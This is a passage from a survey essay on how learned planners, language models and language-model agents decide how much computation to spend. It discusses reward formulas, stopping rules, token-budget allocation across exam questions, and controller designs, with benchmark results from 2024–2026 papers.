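The network also favours short paths without measuring their length, because a short path usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. They call it a *mesa-optimizer*, a term for a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They also note that, unlike the training reward, the values on its maps don't include a penalty for each step.

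Later work on Sokoban has studied how much computation each move needs. In tests with a small computing budget per move, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that the best network with memory had four layers, while the best one without memory had eight and scored lower. A network with memory can continue its plan at the next move, so it has less need to finish planning before the current one.

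### Learning when a quick reaction is enough

Recent controllers usually account explicitly for the computation they use again. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that game-playing agents typically don't use less computation as they get better. Their method shows agents how much computation they use and lets them control when to use it.

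In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a controller that repeatedly chooses between reacting and planning. A reaction takes one pass through a network that is reliable only on the kinds of task it was trained on. A planner with an accurate model of the world works everywhere but delays the agent. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and planning adds 0.5 for every move the plan covers, so the total penalty is 15 for ten planned moves and 10 for ten reactions.

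The controller's inputs are an uncertainty score from four copies of the reactive network, the distance to the goal, and the controller's last choice, none of which directly measures whether a reaction will be good. It stores four sets of these inputs. Each fixed strategy in the table either always reacts or always makes plans of one length.

| Task | Total cost, learned controller | Total cost, best fixed strategy |
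| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 |
| Moving a robot arm round obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| Moving freely round obstacles | 39.6 | 41.2 |

These fixed strategies were easy to beat because half the tasks were unfamiliar to the reactive network. The comparison doesn't include a simple rule that plans whenever the uncertainty score is high, so part of the gain may not require reinforcement learning. But removing the memory of earlier readings raised the average cost over the five tasks from 24.1 to 43.5, probably because the controller could no longer tell whether the agent was making progress.

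As planning became more expensive, the controller planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that it had learned when to plan but not how long to plan for. But it did adjust the length when they made the results of actions slightly random. Long plans then fell from about 20% to 5% of its choices, because errors build up over a long plan.

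In a final experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive network kept learning from the moves the planner made whenever the controller chose to plan in an unfamiliar situation. The uncertainty scores fell, and the controller planned less and less until it only reacted. This agrees with the theoretical result that an agent with the best response to every situation gains nothing from further computation.

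## Language models deciding how much to reason

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through its network. When the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, every token of this *chain of thought* is a computation in the sense of the metalevel MDP. The token changes the text that the rest of the output depends on, and so the chance that the answer will be right, without changing anything in the outside world. Stopping means ending the reasoning and giving an answer. Each additional token adds to the user's fee if another company runs the model, or takes up computing time if the user runs it.

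A language model can gain time to compute by writing more, whereas the Sokoban network could do so only by walking in circles. The model controls whether to reason at all, how long to continue, and how to divide a fixed number of tokens among several questions. Nobody can calculate the best choices by working backwards from every possible continuation, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ continuations of just ten tokens. Researchers therefore train the model to make the choices, or have a separate program make them using a simple rule.

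### Rewarding a chain for its benefit minus its length

An early method applied the value of computation directly. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, gave a chain of thought $z$ the reward

$$R(z) = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer, $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to that answer, and $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain. The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the log-probability of the correct answer. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the paper's value, ten extra tokens are worthwhile only if they multiply the probability of the correct answer by at least 2.7.

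The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes four chains for each question. At first, worked examples in the prompt show it how.
2. The training program calculates the reward for each chain and subtracts the average reward for that question.
3. It keeps the chains with above-average rewards.
4. It fine-tunes the original model on those chains, and the resulting model writes the next set.

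After five rounds of training on questions about science, common sense, school mathematics and logic, an open model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.5% with 146 tokens of reasoning per question. STaR, a similar method that selects chains of reasoning only by whether they reach the correct answer, scored 61.9% with 215 tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but the reduction in tokens is clear. The training also made the length of reasoning depend more on the question. A smaller model wrote up to 50% fewer tokens on questions it could answer without reasoning than on the others, a larger difference than STaR produced.

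The reward covers the whole chain, so it doesn't penalise a token that helps only in combination with later ones. But subtracting the average in step 2 cancels the term $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is the same for every chain on a question. Training therefore compares chains only with each other, not with answering at once. A model can learn to skip reasoning only if some of the chains it writes are already very short.

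### Training only the first decision

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, made models answer with and without reasoning equally often during training. The models write their reasoning in a marked section before the answer, and the first token in that section determines whether the model reasons. After a single line break it reasons, and after a double line break it closes the section immediately. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers, half of them with reasoning and half without. Then, for each of about 1,000 questions, the model answered eight times with reasoning and eight times without. The training program counted the correct answers with and without reasoning and adjusted only the probability of the first token.

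This needs far less computing because the program doesn't have to adjust the model for thousands of later tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 8 billion parameters, it takes 2% of the computing used by AdaptThink, an earlier method that trains on whole chains. Their estimate assumes 8,000 fine-tuning examples, but they describe using 40,000, which would raise the figure to about 7%.

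The reward for answering directly is high if the model's direct answers to this question are more successful than its direct answers to the other questions in the batch, and the reward for reasoning works the same way. There is no penalty per token. Kim and colleagues multiply the reward for direct answers by 17/16 to encourage them, but they then divide each reward by the spread of rewards for the same option, which cancels the multiplier. How often the trained model reasons therefore depends largely on which questions it was trained on.

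To judge the trained model's choices, we can compare it with the original model deciding whether to reason by tossing a weighted coin. The coin is weighted so that both models reason equally often overall. The table gives accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. The coin figures follow from the original model's scores with and without reasoning.

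| Model and test | Share of questions with reasoning | Trained model | Weighted coin | Always reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 25% | 90.5 | 87.2 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 56% | 52.9 | 53.0 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 53% | 42.5 | 44.2 | 64.8 |
| Exaone4-1.2B, MATH500 | 26% | 83.5 | 79.5 | 91.0 |
| Exaone4-1.2B, AIME 2024 | 22% | 33.8 | 28.9 | 54.0 |
| Exaone4-1.2B, AIME 2025 | 23% | 27.3 | 21.9 | 43.8 |

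The smaller model beat a coin flip by four to five points on every test, but the larger one beat it only on the easier problems. On the competition problems, either the larger model's choices were no better than chance, or fine-tuning made its answers worse and hid the benefit of good choices. Kim and colleagues also found that the probability of the first token was only weakly related to whether a direct answer would be correct. On another model, AdaptThink averaged 56.5% on two tests, compared with 51.3% for their method, which takes less compute to train.

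### Rewarding progress along the way

A model that has started to reason must also decide when to stop. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, first tested whether accuracy keeps improving as reasoning gets longer. They divided the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model into episodes, starting a new one at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They then cut the reasoning off after different numbers of episodes and made the model answer. On problems where the full reasoning had six to ten episodes, accuracy rose with each one. Where it had more than 40, further episodes did not steadily improve accuracy and sometimes made the answer worse. Stopping sooner and taking a majority vote among several quick answers often worked better for the same amount of computation.

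Qu and colleagues blame the usual method of training, which rewards a model only for a correct final answer. If the answer is right, this training reinforces every episode in the chain, including those that contributed nothing. They therefore added a reward for the *progress* made by each episode $z_j$:

$$r(z_j) = J(z_1,\ldots,z_j) - J(z_1,\ldots,z_{j-1})$$

$J$ is the probability that the model would answer correctly if it had to stop at a given point. Suppose it is 0.3 at the start, 0.2 after the first episode, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The rewards for the three episodes are then -0.1, 0.5 and -0.1.

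Apart from the missing cost, this is the myopic value of an episode, since it compares stopping just after the episode with stopping just before it. But whether it trains a short-sighted model depends on how the training assigns credit. Like Hay's shaping rewards, the three rewards add up to the overall improvement, which here is 0.3. If the training credited the first episode with its own reward and all later ones, the episode would earn 0.3 and the model would learn to repeat it. The general objective of Qu and colleagues credits an episode only with its own progress, so the bonus discourages the first episode even if the second depended on it. This is like the $\gamma = 0$ setting in the work of Guez and colleagues. The objective also rewards a correct final answer, and that reward can outweigh the bonus.

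The two versions that Qu and colleagues ran are less short-sighted than this objective. One fine-tunes the model on each chain up to the point where $J$ is highest, provided that it leads to a correct answer. In the example, it would keep the first two episodes, including the unpromising first one, and drop the third. The other version interrupts a chain after a random number of episodes and runs the model several times from that point, with half the runs answering at once and half continuing to reason. The difference between the two groups reflects the value of continuing, including whatever later episodes contribute, so it is closer to the full value of computation than to the myopic estimate. However, it is the value of continuing to reason as the model currently does, which may be far from optimal.

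The second version gave these average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, for two small models that had already learned to reason at length:

| Further training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| Reward for correct answers | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| Reward for correct answers, with a length penalty | 50.8 | not tested |
| Reward for correct answers and progress | 55.9 | 47.1 |

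Rewarding progress produced gains two to three times as large as rewarding correct answers alone, but they were still only one or two points. It also saved tokens. When the second model's answer was chosen by a vote among several attempts, the model needed about a fifth as many tokens as before training to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024. Training on correct answers alone left it needing 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as rewarding progress did.

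The length penalty lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, but the per-token penalty used by De Sabbata and colleagues did no visible harm. Their questions were much easier, and a fixed penalty per token probably does more harm when a correct answer requires thousands of tokens. Rewarding progress avoids this problem because a long chain isn't penalized as long as it keeps improving the answer. However, this method needed more computation during training, and Qu and colleagues didn't compare the methods using equal total computation.

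### When looking one round ahead is optimal

A separate program can control the stopping instead if it has a way to score each answer. In *self-refinement*, a language model writes a piece of code, the program tests it and reports the score, and the model tries to improve it. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out when the program should end this loop. They make the following assumptions:

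- The program keeps the best version so far, so its score $x$, between 0 and 1, never falls.
- What the next round may bring depends only on the present score, and starting from a higher score never leads to a lower one.
- The higher the score already is, the less a further round adds to it.
- Every round costs the same amount $c$, and a final score of $x$ is worth $\beta x$.

The optimal policy then stops as soon as the score reaches a fixed threshold, which is the same whether one round remains or nine. To see why, consider a score at which one more round isn't worth its cost. After that round, the score would be the same or higher, and yet another round would be worth no more than the first. The program would therefore stop at that point however many rounds it had left, so the remaining rounds add nothing to the value of continuing. Only the next round matters, and the threshold $\alpha^*$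 is the score at which that round just pays for itself:

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,x_{k+1} - x_k \mid x_k = \alpha^*\,] = c$$

If each round closes a fifth of the gap to a perfect score and costs 1 cent, the program should stop when its score reaches 0.95 if a perfect score is worth a dollar, and 0.5 if it is worth 10 cents.

Diminishing returns make the same argument apply here from the first round, whereas in the sampling problem with a sure 0.7 it applied only after many samples.

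Hammar and colleagues measured how three small commercial models improved their code on 50 programming tasks over ten rounds. Most of the improvement in speed and memory use came in the first three or four rounds. They fitted a statistical model to the scores, found the best threshold by simulation, and tested it on 50 other tasks. For all three models and four values of $\beta$, the threshold had a higher net value than an adaptive rule from earlier work and any fixed number of rounds from one to six.

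However, the diminishing returns they observed are an average over many tasks. Code that fails a test scores zero, so if a program has two bugs and the model fixes one per round, the first fix doesn't change the score. The rule would treat this program exactly like one the model will never repair, continuing from a score of zero only if another round from zero, on average, raises the score enough to justify running it. A rule that distinguished the half-repaired program could do better, but it would need more information than the score and would have to look two rounds ahead.

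### Sharing a budget among questions

All these methods consider one question at a time. When several questions share a budget, the value of using a token on one question must be weighed against what it could contribute to another. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models make this trade-off. Each model took an exam of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a point value beside each question and one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The model could answer in any order, skip questions and come back to them. The study covered five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two versions of the much larger DeepSeek-V4.

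Fan and colleagues used the question numbers that the models wrote in their reasoning to estimate how many tokens they used on each question. They calculated rank correlations, which run from -1 to 1, between those token counts and three properties of the questions. The correlations for position and difficulty each control for the other.

| Tokens spent, correlated with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
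| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position in the exam | -0.17 | -0.38 | -0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, with a correlation of about 0.68 at every length, and used progressively fewer tokens on later ones. They used more tokens on hard questions, but this effect shrank as the budget tightened. Fan and colleagues infer that a model keeps going once it has started a hard question, rather than deciding beforehand that the question deserves more work.

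The models went through each exam in order, and their budget didn't reach many of the questions most worth attempting. The five open models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in short exams but only 40% in exams of 20, and the smaller DeepSeek model reached only 23%. To measure each question's value, Fan and colleagues had each model attempt every question separately with a generous limit. They valued a question at its points divided by the tokens the model used, or at zero if the model got it wrong. In exams of ten questions with random point values, the questions a model worked on overlapped 59% with the most valuable ones, the same as chance would give, and 76% with the earliest ones. About a third of all tokens went to questions the model couldn't solve even when given them separately.

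The order of the questions could therefore affect scores a lot. When easy questions carried the most points, moving the hard ones to the front lowered the two DeepSeek models' scores by 16 and 19 percentage points on average, because the models still started near the top. The open models' scores mostly changed little.

A simple alternative is to split the budget equally and give each question its own run. Compared with this, scores on the shared exam were 2.6 points higher with five questions but 5 points lower with 20, where all seven models did worse. Part of that 5-point gap may come from having many questions in one prompt.

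Fan and colleagues also tried to fix this by telling the models that some questions were harder than others and asking them to plan how to divide their reasoning among the questions. In exams of 20 questions, this raised the share the open models worked on from 40% to 54%, but they still went largely in order, and the points each question was worth influenced their choices no more than before. Hinting that they could skip questions helped about half as much, and suggesting that they recheck answers didn't help. On a second set of exams, about the output of short computer programs, the models followed the given order almost perfectly, and the planning prompt barely changed how many questions they reached.

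### Estimating a gain and weighing it against a price

A model could ignore the value of a computation because it can't estimate the gain, or because it has an estimate but fails to weigh it against the price. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, separated these two causes in an artificial task. The learner predicts yes-or-no labels for 16 inputs using simple rules, and can pay to start considering a richer set of rules. Whether it should pay depends on the expected gain per round, the number of rounds left and the price, and they could calculate the best choice for a single decision exactly.

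Small networks trained only on their total score learned to make this choice almost correctly, but language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no such training did not. When Li and colleagues told these models the gain per round and had them answer immediately, the models responded to the gain but took little account of the price or the rounds left. Three models that could reason first weighed the gain, the price and the rounds left in about the right proportions. When they weren't told the gain, only one finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain from the observations. So a language model may need a chain of thought just to judge whether a computation is worth doing, which is the regress that Lin and colleagues described.

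*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains both abilities for exams with a shared token budget. The paper treats such an exam as a version of the knapsack problem. For each question, the model picks one level of effort, which uses some of the budget and may earn a point. The number of tokens needed becomes known only as the model uses them, and the model must take the questions in a fixed order, so it can't recover tokens used on an early one. Finding the best division of the budget is NP-hard even when the token counts are known in advance, so Zhao and colleagues train a policy instead of calculating one.

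In the first stage, the model learns to predict a token range before each solution: under 256, 256 to 512, more than 512, or "skip". The labels come from the model's own attempts, with the range that the solution needed for a question it solved and "skip" for one it failed every time. In the second stage, the model is trained by reinforcement learning on exams of three questions with 1,024 tokens in total. It earns a point for a question only if the answer is correct and the number of tokens used falls in the predicted range.

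Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives its average score out of 3 on exams where harder questions come earlier.

| Version | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| First stage only | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Both stages | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Both stages, without predicted levels | 1.19 | 0.68 |

With 512 tokens, the trained model scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 400 times its size and scored 0.49. The predicted levels slightly hurt performance at the training budget but helped a lot at half that budget. The predictions were right 87 to 92% of the time, though this partly reflects the reward, since a model can make its prediction correct by writing to the predicted length.

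Better rationing explains only part of the improvement. With a much looser budget of 4,096 tokens, the trained model still scored 1.13 and the original 0.64, a gap of 0.49 that must come mostly from better answers. With 512 tokens the gap was 0.78, so better use of a tight budget probably explains the remaining 0.29, a little over a third of that gap. The trained model also kept an advantage in exams of four and five questions, lengths not used in training. But because Zhao and colleagues fixed the order of the questions, a model couldn't learn from their training to look for the most valuable question first. The models in Fan and colleagues' exams were free to do this but mostly didn't.

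## Language-model agents choosing their next piece of work

A language-model agent, a program that calls a model many times and may use tools, can spend hundreds of calls on one problem and has to list its own possible tasks, rather than work through a fixed list of questions as a model does in an exam. If it has a proof with one doubtful step, it can try to justify that step, check the whole argument, combine the proof with an earlier attempt, start again with another method, or stop and submit what it has. Such agents come closest of all the systems so far to Gwern's picture of a tool that plans its own work.

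Each of these options is a computation in a metalevel MDP, but it is much larger than a token or a simulated game, and nobody can list its possible results. Tuisov points out that the full record of past computations and results can always serve as the state, and that under a fixed budget the state must also include the remaining budget. An agent's record can exceed a million characters, so solving the MDP is infeasible. Designers instead have a language model read the record and choose. In *ATLAS* (2026), for example, a model reads all the candidate answers and decides each time whether to explore further or stop, without a formula or a trained controller.

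### A controller with four stages

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, divide the agent into workers, which work on the problem, and a controller, which decides what work to order. Every result goes into a memory under its own label. The controller carries only a short summary of progress from one decision to the next, but it can look up any stored result in full. In each cycle it goes through four stages:

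1. *Assess* reads the new results and updates the summary. On reasoning problems it also calls each candidate solution likely correct, incomplete or fundamentally flawed.
2. *Propose* lists possible next steps. It doesn't see the remaining budget, so it has no reason to leave out expensive ideas.
3. *Evaluate* does see the budget. It rates each proposal as high, medium or low value and recommends one or more of them, or recommends stopping.
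4. *Dispatch* gives the workers their instructions and the earlier results they need.

The controller uses the same command for every kind of work. A worker given no earlier results makes a fresh attempt, one given a proof and a criticism of it can repair the proof, and one given several partial solutions can combine them. The controller can't write an answer itself, so it has to submit something a worker has produced.

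Dahal and colleagues didn't train the controller. Each stage is an ordinary language model following written instructions, and a "high value" rating is the model's judgement, not a calculated quantity. The four stages take at least four model calls per cycle, which count against the same budget as the workers' calls. On reasoning problems, where each worker is a single call, a controller that ordered one worker per cycle would use 80 out of 100 calls on control. With 16 workers per cycle, it would use 20 of the 100 calls on control.

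The paper illustrates the memory with five entries that show the decisions made during a proof. Three workers first try induction, the pigeonhole principle and generating functions. The controller then stores a note that the induction proof never establishes its base case, $n = 1$. Next it asks for the proof to be repaired, and a worker supplies the missing case.

The controller must now decide whether to submit the repaired proof. Its instructions allow it to submit only if *Assess* has rated the proof likely correct, no open question affects the proof, and every remaining proposal has low value. If in doubt, the controller must continue, for instance by ordering an independent check of the repair.

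### Gains at equal allowances

For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a direct-control agent that orders the same workers but chooses each action in a single call, with the whole history of the run in its context. They tested both agents with three models on four benchmarks:

- IMO ProofBench-Advanced has 30 proof problems in the style of the mathematical olympiad.
- ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule that transforms coloured grids.
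- LongCoT-mini has 507 problems in subjects such as logic, chemistry and chess that take many dependent steps.
- ProgramBench has 200 programs to rebuild from their documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read.

Each agent could use up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, where each worker is a coding agent that makes many calls itself. The table gives percentage scores, first for direct control and then for the four-stage controller.

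| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | 82.7 / 91.3 | 93.3 / 94.6 | 78.0 / 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5 / 84.2 | 75.8 / 79.2 | 77.5 / 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini | 53.5 / 62.7 | 64.7 / 65.1 | 65.3 / 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 / 48.7 | 63.7 / 71.5 | 65.3 / 67.2 |

The four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points per benchmark. Some individual gains are small. Opus 4.8 gained 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-2, which is three puzzles, and 2.2 points on the proofs, which is less than one complete proof. The consistency across models and benchmarks is better evidence than any single gain. On ProgramBench, the controller also beat two commercial coding agents running on the same models. Codex scored 58.0% with GPT-5.5, and Claude Code scored 65.5% with Opus 4.8.

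A larger allowance helped the four-stage controller more than it helped direct control. When the ProgramBench allowance rose from 400 to 1,200 calls, the four-stage controller's score with GPT-5.5 rose from 64.1% to 71.5%, while direct control stayed near 64%. With Opus 4.8, the four-stage controller scored 56.6% at 400 calls, against 62.7% for direct control, but was ahead at 1,200. Dahal and colleagues think the benefit of the extra control calls takes time to outweigh the calls they use up.

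Although both controllers had the same allowance of 1,200 calls, direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after about 18% of them, or roughly 216, whereas the four-stage controller used nearly its whole allowance with every model. Their instructions may explain part of this difference. The four-stage controller is instructed to continue whenever it is in doubt, while the direct agent is instructed only to finish when the program is ready. Giving the direct agent the same stopping instruction would show how much the four stages themselves contribute.

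More calls alone don't explain the difference between the two controllers. With Opus 4.8, direct control roughly doubled its calls, from 376 to 768, and gained only 2.6 points. The four-stage controller also built much more on earlier results. On the olympiad proofs with Gemini, its workers produced about twice as many results as direct control's, with about ten times as many recorded links between them. In one ARC-AGI-2 run, direct control made six separate attempts and four short follow-ups, while the four-stage controller made more attempts and also connected its later work to earlier results.

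The controller often judged the results more accurately than the workers that produced them. If we pick one correct and one incorrect proof by Gemini at random, the workers' own confidence ranks the correct one higher 55% of the time, close to chance. The controller's verdict does so 88% of the time (counting each tie as half). Since the experiment changed the stages, the summary and the memory together, it can't show which of them raised the scores.

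On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the four-stage controller did worse than direct control. A preliminary look at the runs suggested that extra checking had led the model to change correct answers. In a metalevel MDP with accurate beliefs, a computation can waste resources but can't lower the expected quality of the decision, because the system can ignore a result that doesn't help. A language model doesn't always ignore a bad result, so one more check can have negative value even if it took no time or compute.

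### Steering one chain of thought

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a controller for a narrower job. It is a separate language model with 4 billion parameters that supervises another model's chain of thought. The supervised model, called the reasoner, stays unchanged. Whenever the reasoner finishes a paragraph, the controller reads the problem and the reasoning so far and picks one of four actions:

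- *Continue* adds nothing.
- *Fast think* adds a sentence that asks for only the essential steps.
- *Skip think* adds a sentence that asks the reasoner to go to the answer with as little reasoning as possible.
- *Stop think* adds a sentence that asks for the conclusion.

The controller receives no token budget, confidence score or information about the reasoner's internal activity. It also has no action for prompting a check or a different method. When Wen and colleagues added a "check" action, accuracy fell and the reasoning grew longer on all five benchmarks in that test.

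They trained the controller by reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight runs per problem. A wrong answer earns -1. A correct answer earns between 1 and 1.5, with shorter correct runs earning more than longer ones. If three runs succeed with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. The training program subtracts the average reward of the eight runs from each run's reward and applies the difference to every decision in that run. An early decision to continue can therefore earn credit for a correct answer thousands of tokens later, as in the $\gamma = 1$ setting of Guez and colleagues.

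This reward gives the controller no incentive to abandon a hopeless problem, because a wrong answer earns -1 whether it took 500 tokens or 10,000.

Wen and colleagues print several complete runs. In one, $z$ is a complex number other than 1 with $z^5 = 1$, and the task is to find $z + 1/z + z^2 + 1/z^2$. The controller made six decisions:

| What the reasoner had just written | Decision |
| --- | --- |
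| The problem in its own words | Continue |
| A description of the fifth roots of 1 | Fast think |
| A plan to simplify the powers of $z$ | Continue |
| The sum rewritten as $z + z^4 + z^2 + z^3$ | Continue |
| The same sum in order of powers | Continue |
| "All five roots add up to 0, so the sum is -1?", in effect | Stop think |

The controller prompted the reasoner to conclude when its answer, -1, still had a question mark after it. The run took 957 tokens, including the written solution. Without the controller, the reasoner also found -1, but then confirmed it with cosines, a factorisation and other roots, using 7,043 tokens in total.

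The next table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. The controller trained only with the first reasoner.

| Reasoner | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Reduction in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3 | 59.0 | 47% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3 | 62.1 | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 70.5 | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0 | 74.1 | 54% |

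The controller saved many tokens with every reasoner, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the first reasoner improved from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems, but it scored between 31% and 44% with four other reward settings. The controller added modest overhead, and the average time per problem fell by 50 to 73% with both models on one graphics processor.

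Training mattered more than the size of the controller. Wen and colleagues gave the same job to five much more capable models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen-3.8-Max, with instructions but no training. All five made the first reasoner less accurate on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, and none matched the trained controller on any of five benchmarks. Most of them cut the reasoning too short, as the small controller did before training. On the hardest problems, the untrained controller chose "fast think" 87% of the time and "continue" less than 1%. After training, it chose "continue" 77% of the time. During training, accuracy on test problems rose from about 79% to 87% as the average length grew from 1,100 to 1,550 tokens, so the controller was learning to let the reasoner think for longer.

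### How far ahead they look

Both controllers choose one step, see what happens, and choose again. Neither has to predict the value of a sequence of computations.

In MetaCtrl, the controller must reply with a single line and no explanation, so it can't write out what might follow from each choice. Anything it has learned about later effects is in its weights. Its lookahead depth is one, like that of BMPS, but its training took whole runs into account.

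The design of Dahal and colleagues is less restrictive. *Evaluate* estimates how much closer each proposal would bring the agent to a correct answer, so it can credit a step that is useful only in combination with others, such as proving a lemma. If several proposals look valuable, the instructions favour the one that would settle the most open questions. The controller is therefore meta-greedy, in Russell and Wefald's sense, but does not necessarily make the single-step assumption. However, *Evaluate* recommends work only for the present cycle, and new proposals are drawn up in the next. A longer plan would survive only if the controller put it in the summary or in a stored note.

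The ProgramBench instructions tell the agent to decide whether to stop by asking, "would one more worker dispatch add more than nothing?" Taken literally, this is a myopic test that ignores how much computing the dispatch would use, and even so, a controller that applied it would stop at once in the tornado example. The instructions prevent most such mistakes by requiring the agent to keep lists of features that are broken, unverified or unexplored, and to continue while useful work on them remains. The agent can therefore persist through a long job without predicting how the steps will combine.

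An agent that does better with a larger budget isn't necessarily looking ahead either. Reusing earlier results is also weak evidence of lookahead, since a controller can order a repair when it detects a flaw, without having planned the repair in advance.

Finding a plan in the controller's own reasoning would not show that the plan guided its choice. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) compares the lines of play that language models write out in a game with the moves they then make. A choice model that used only the first level of each written tree predicted the moves better than one that used the whole tree. Where their predictions differed, the one-level model was right more than twice as often. Earlier research on people had found the opposite. The study tested choices of moves, not of computations, but a controller might also write "prove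 the lemma, then combine the proofs" and choose as if it had considered only the lemma.

### Tests that could detect lookahead

A better test would change only what can happen later. Suppose two checks together would settle a question, but neither is useful alone. A controller that estimates the value of the sequence should choose the first check only if the budget allows both. A controller that estimates the value of each check separately would make the same choice whether the budget allowed one check or both. Dahal and colleagues could run this test, because *Evaluate* is given the remaining budget. Their experiments with different budgets compare the scores of whole runs, not choices made from the same state.

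Such a test needs specially designed tasks. *AquaMend* (2026), on agents that act on mistaken beliefs about their surroundings, reports that its standard tests couldn't distinguish its method from two-step lookahead. A further experiment therefore used tasks that required longer and longer chains of evidence. With four possible beliefs, three-step lookahead found the best plan, but two-step lookahead didn't. With six, both did no better than a myopic rule, and their expected loss was 4.00, compared with 3.75 for exact planning. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) similarly objects that agents that simulate two actions ahead still base their early choices on estimates that leave out everything later.

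*Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) shows that a program can choose the right first question without looking ahead. The paper tests programs that ask questions before predicting a label. In one task, a "context" question reveals which block of features contains the clues but nothing about the label itself, so a one-step score that measures information about the label is zero for that question. Another one-step score measures information about the hidden cause of all the answers, here the combination of label and context. A program using this score asked for the context first every time. It predicted 96% of labels correctly, compared with 88% for a three-step lookahead that needed about 6,600 times as much search.

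Sengupta also proves that such a score depends on how the designer describes the hidden cause. Suppose the label is whether two random bits differ, and the program may ask two questions. A correct prediction adds 1 to the reward, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1, so asking for both bits yields 0.8. Suppose the program can also ask an irrelevant question with four equally likely answers. If the description of the cause includes this irrelevant detail, that question scores highest, because its answer carries two bits of information instead of one. The score then leads to a plan worth 0, while two-step lookahead still yields 0.8.

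Sengupta tested formulas, not language-model controllers, but the result suggests testing such controllers by adding irrelevant details to a task and seeing whether their choices change. The details might mislead a controller that relies on a good description of the problem, but wouldn't affect one that works out the consequences of its options. Passing the test wouldn't guarantee better results in practice, since Lin and colleagues found that longer lookahead can hurt when a system predicts its own progress badly.

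### Running both branches to the end

*PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest among 2026 work to measuring the value of computation directly. During training, it restores an agent to the same state twice. One copy gets a short allowance for reasoning before its next action, and the other gets a long one, for example 128 and 1,024 tokens. Both copies then follow the same policy until the task ends. The difference between their final results estimates the value of the extra reasoning, including its effects on all later steps, provided that the agent continues with that policy.

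A small network learns to predict this difference from the history of the task. The program then subtracts a penalty for using budget that later steps may need, and chooses the long allowance if the result is zero or more. On one test of how well an agent uses stored information, this method answered 81.3% of questions correctly, compared with 71.0% for always choosing the short allowance and 74.8% for choosing the long one whenever the budget permitted.

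Yan and colleagues also checked whether it matters that the training looks all the way to the end. On another test of the same kind, a version trained on final results scored 78.7%, and one trained only on the results of the current turn scored 77.4%. The difference is two correct answers out of 155 questions, and each version had only 24 pairs of runs to learn from. This is the right comparison to make, but the experiment is much too small to show whether training on final results works better.

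The same method could measure the choices of the four-stage controller. Researchers would stop a run, carry out each proposal in a separate copy, and continue every copy to the end. They could then check whether the ratings from *Evaluate* predict the final results or only the immediate improvement. Ten stopping points with three proposals each, repeated five times to average out chance, would need 150 continuations. On ProgramBench, where a run may use 1,200 calls, that could mean up to 180,000 calls. Neither Dahal and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues report such a comparison, so their results can't show whether either controller considers later computations when it chooses the first.
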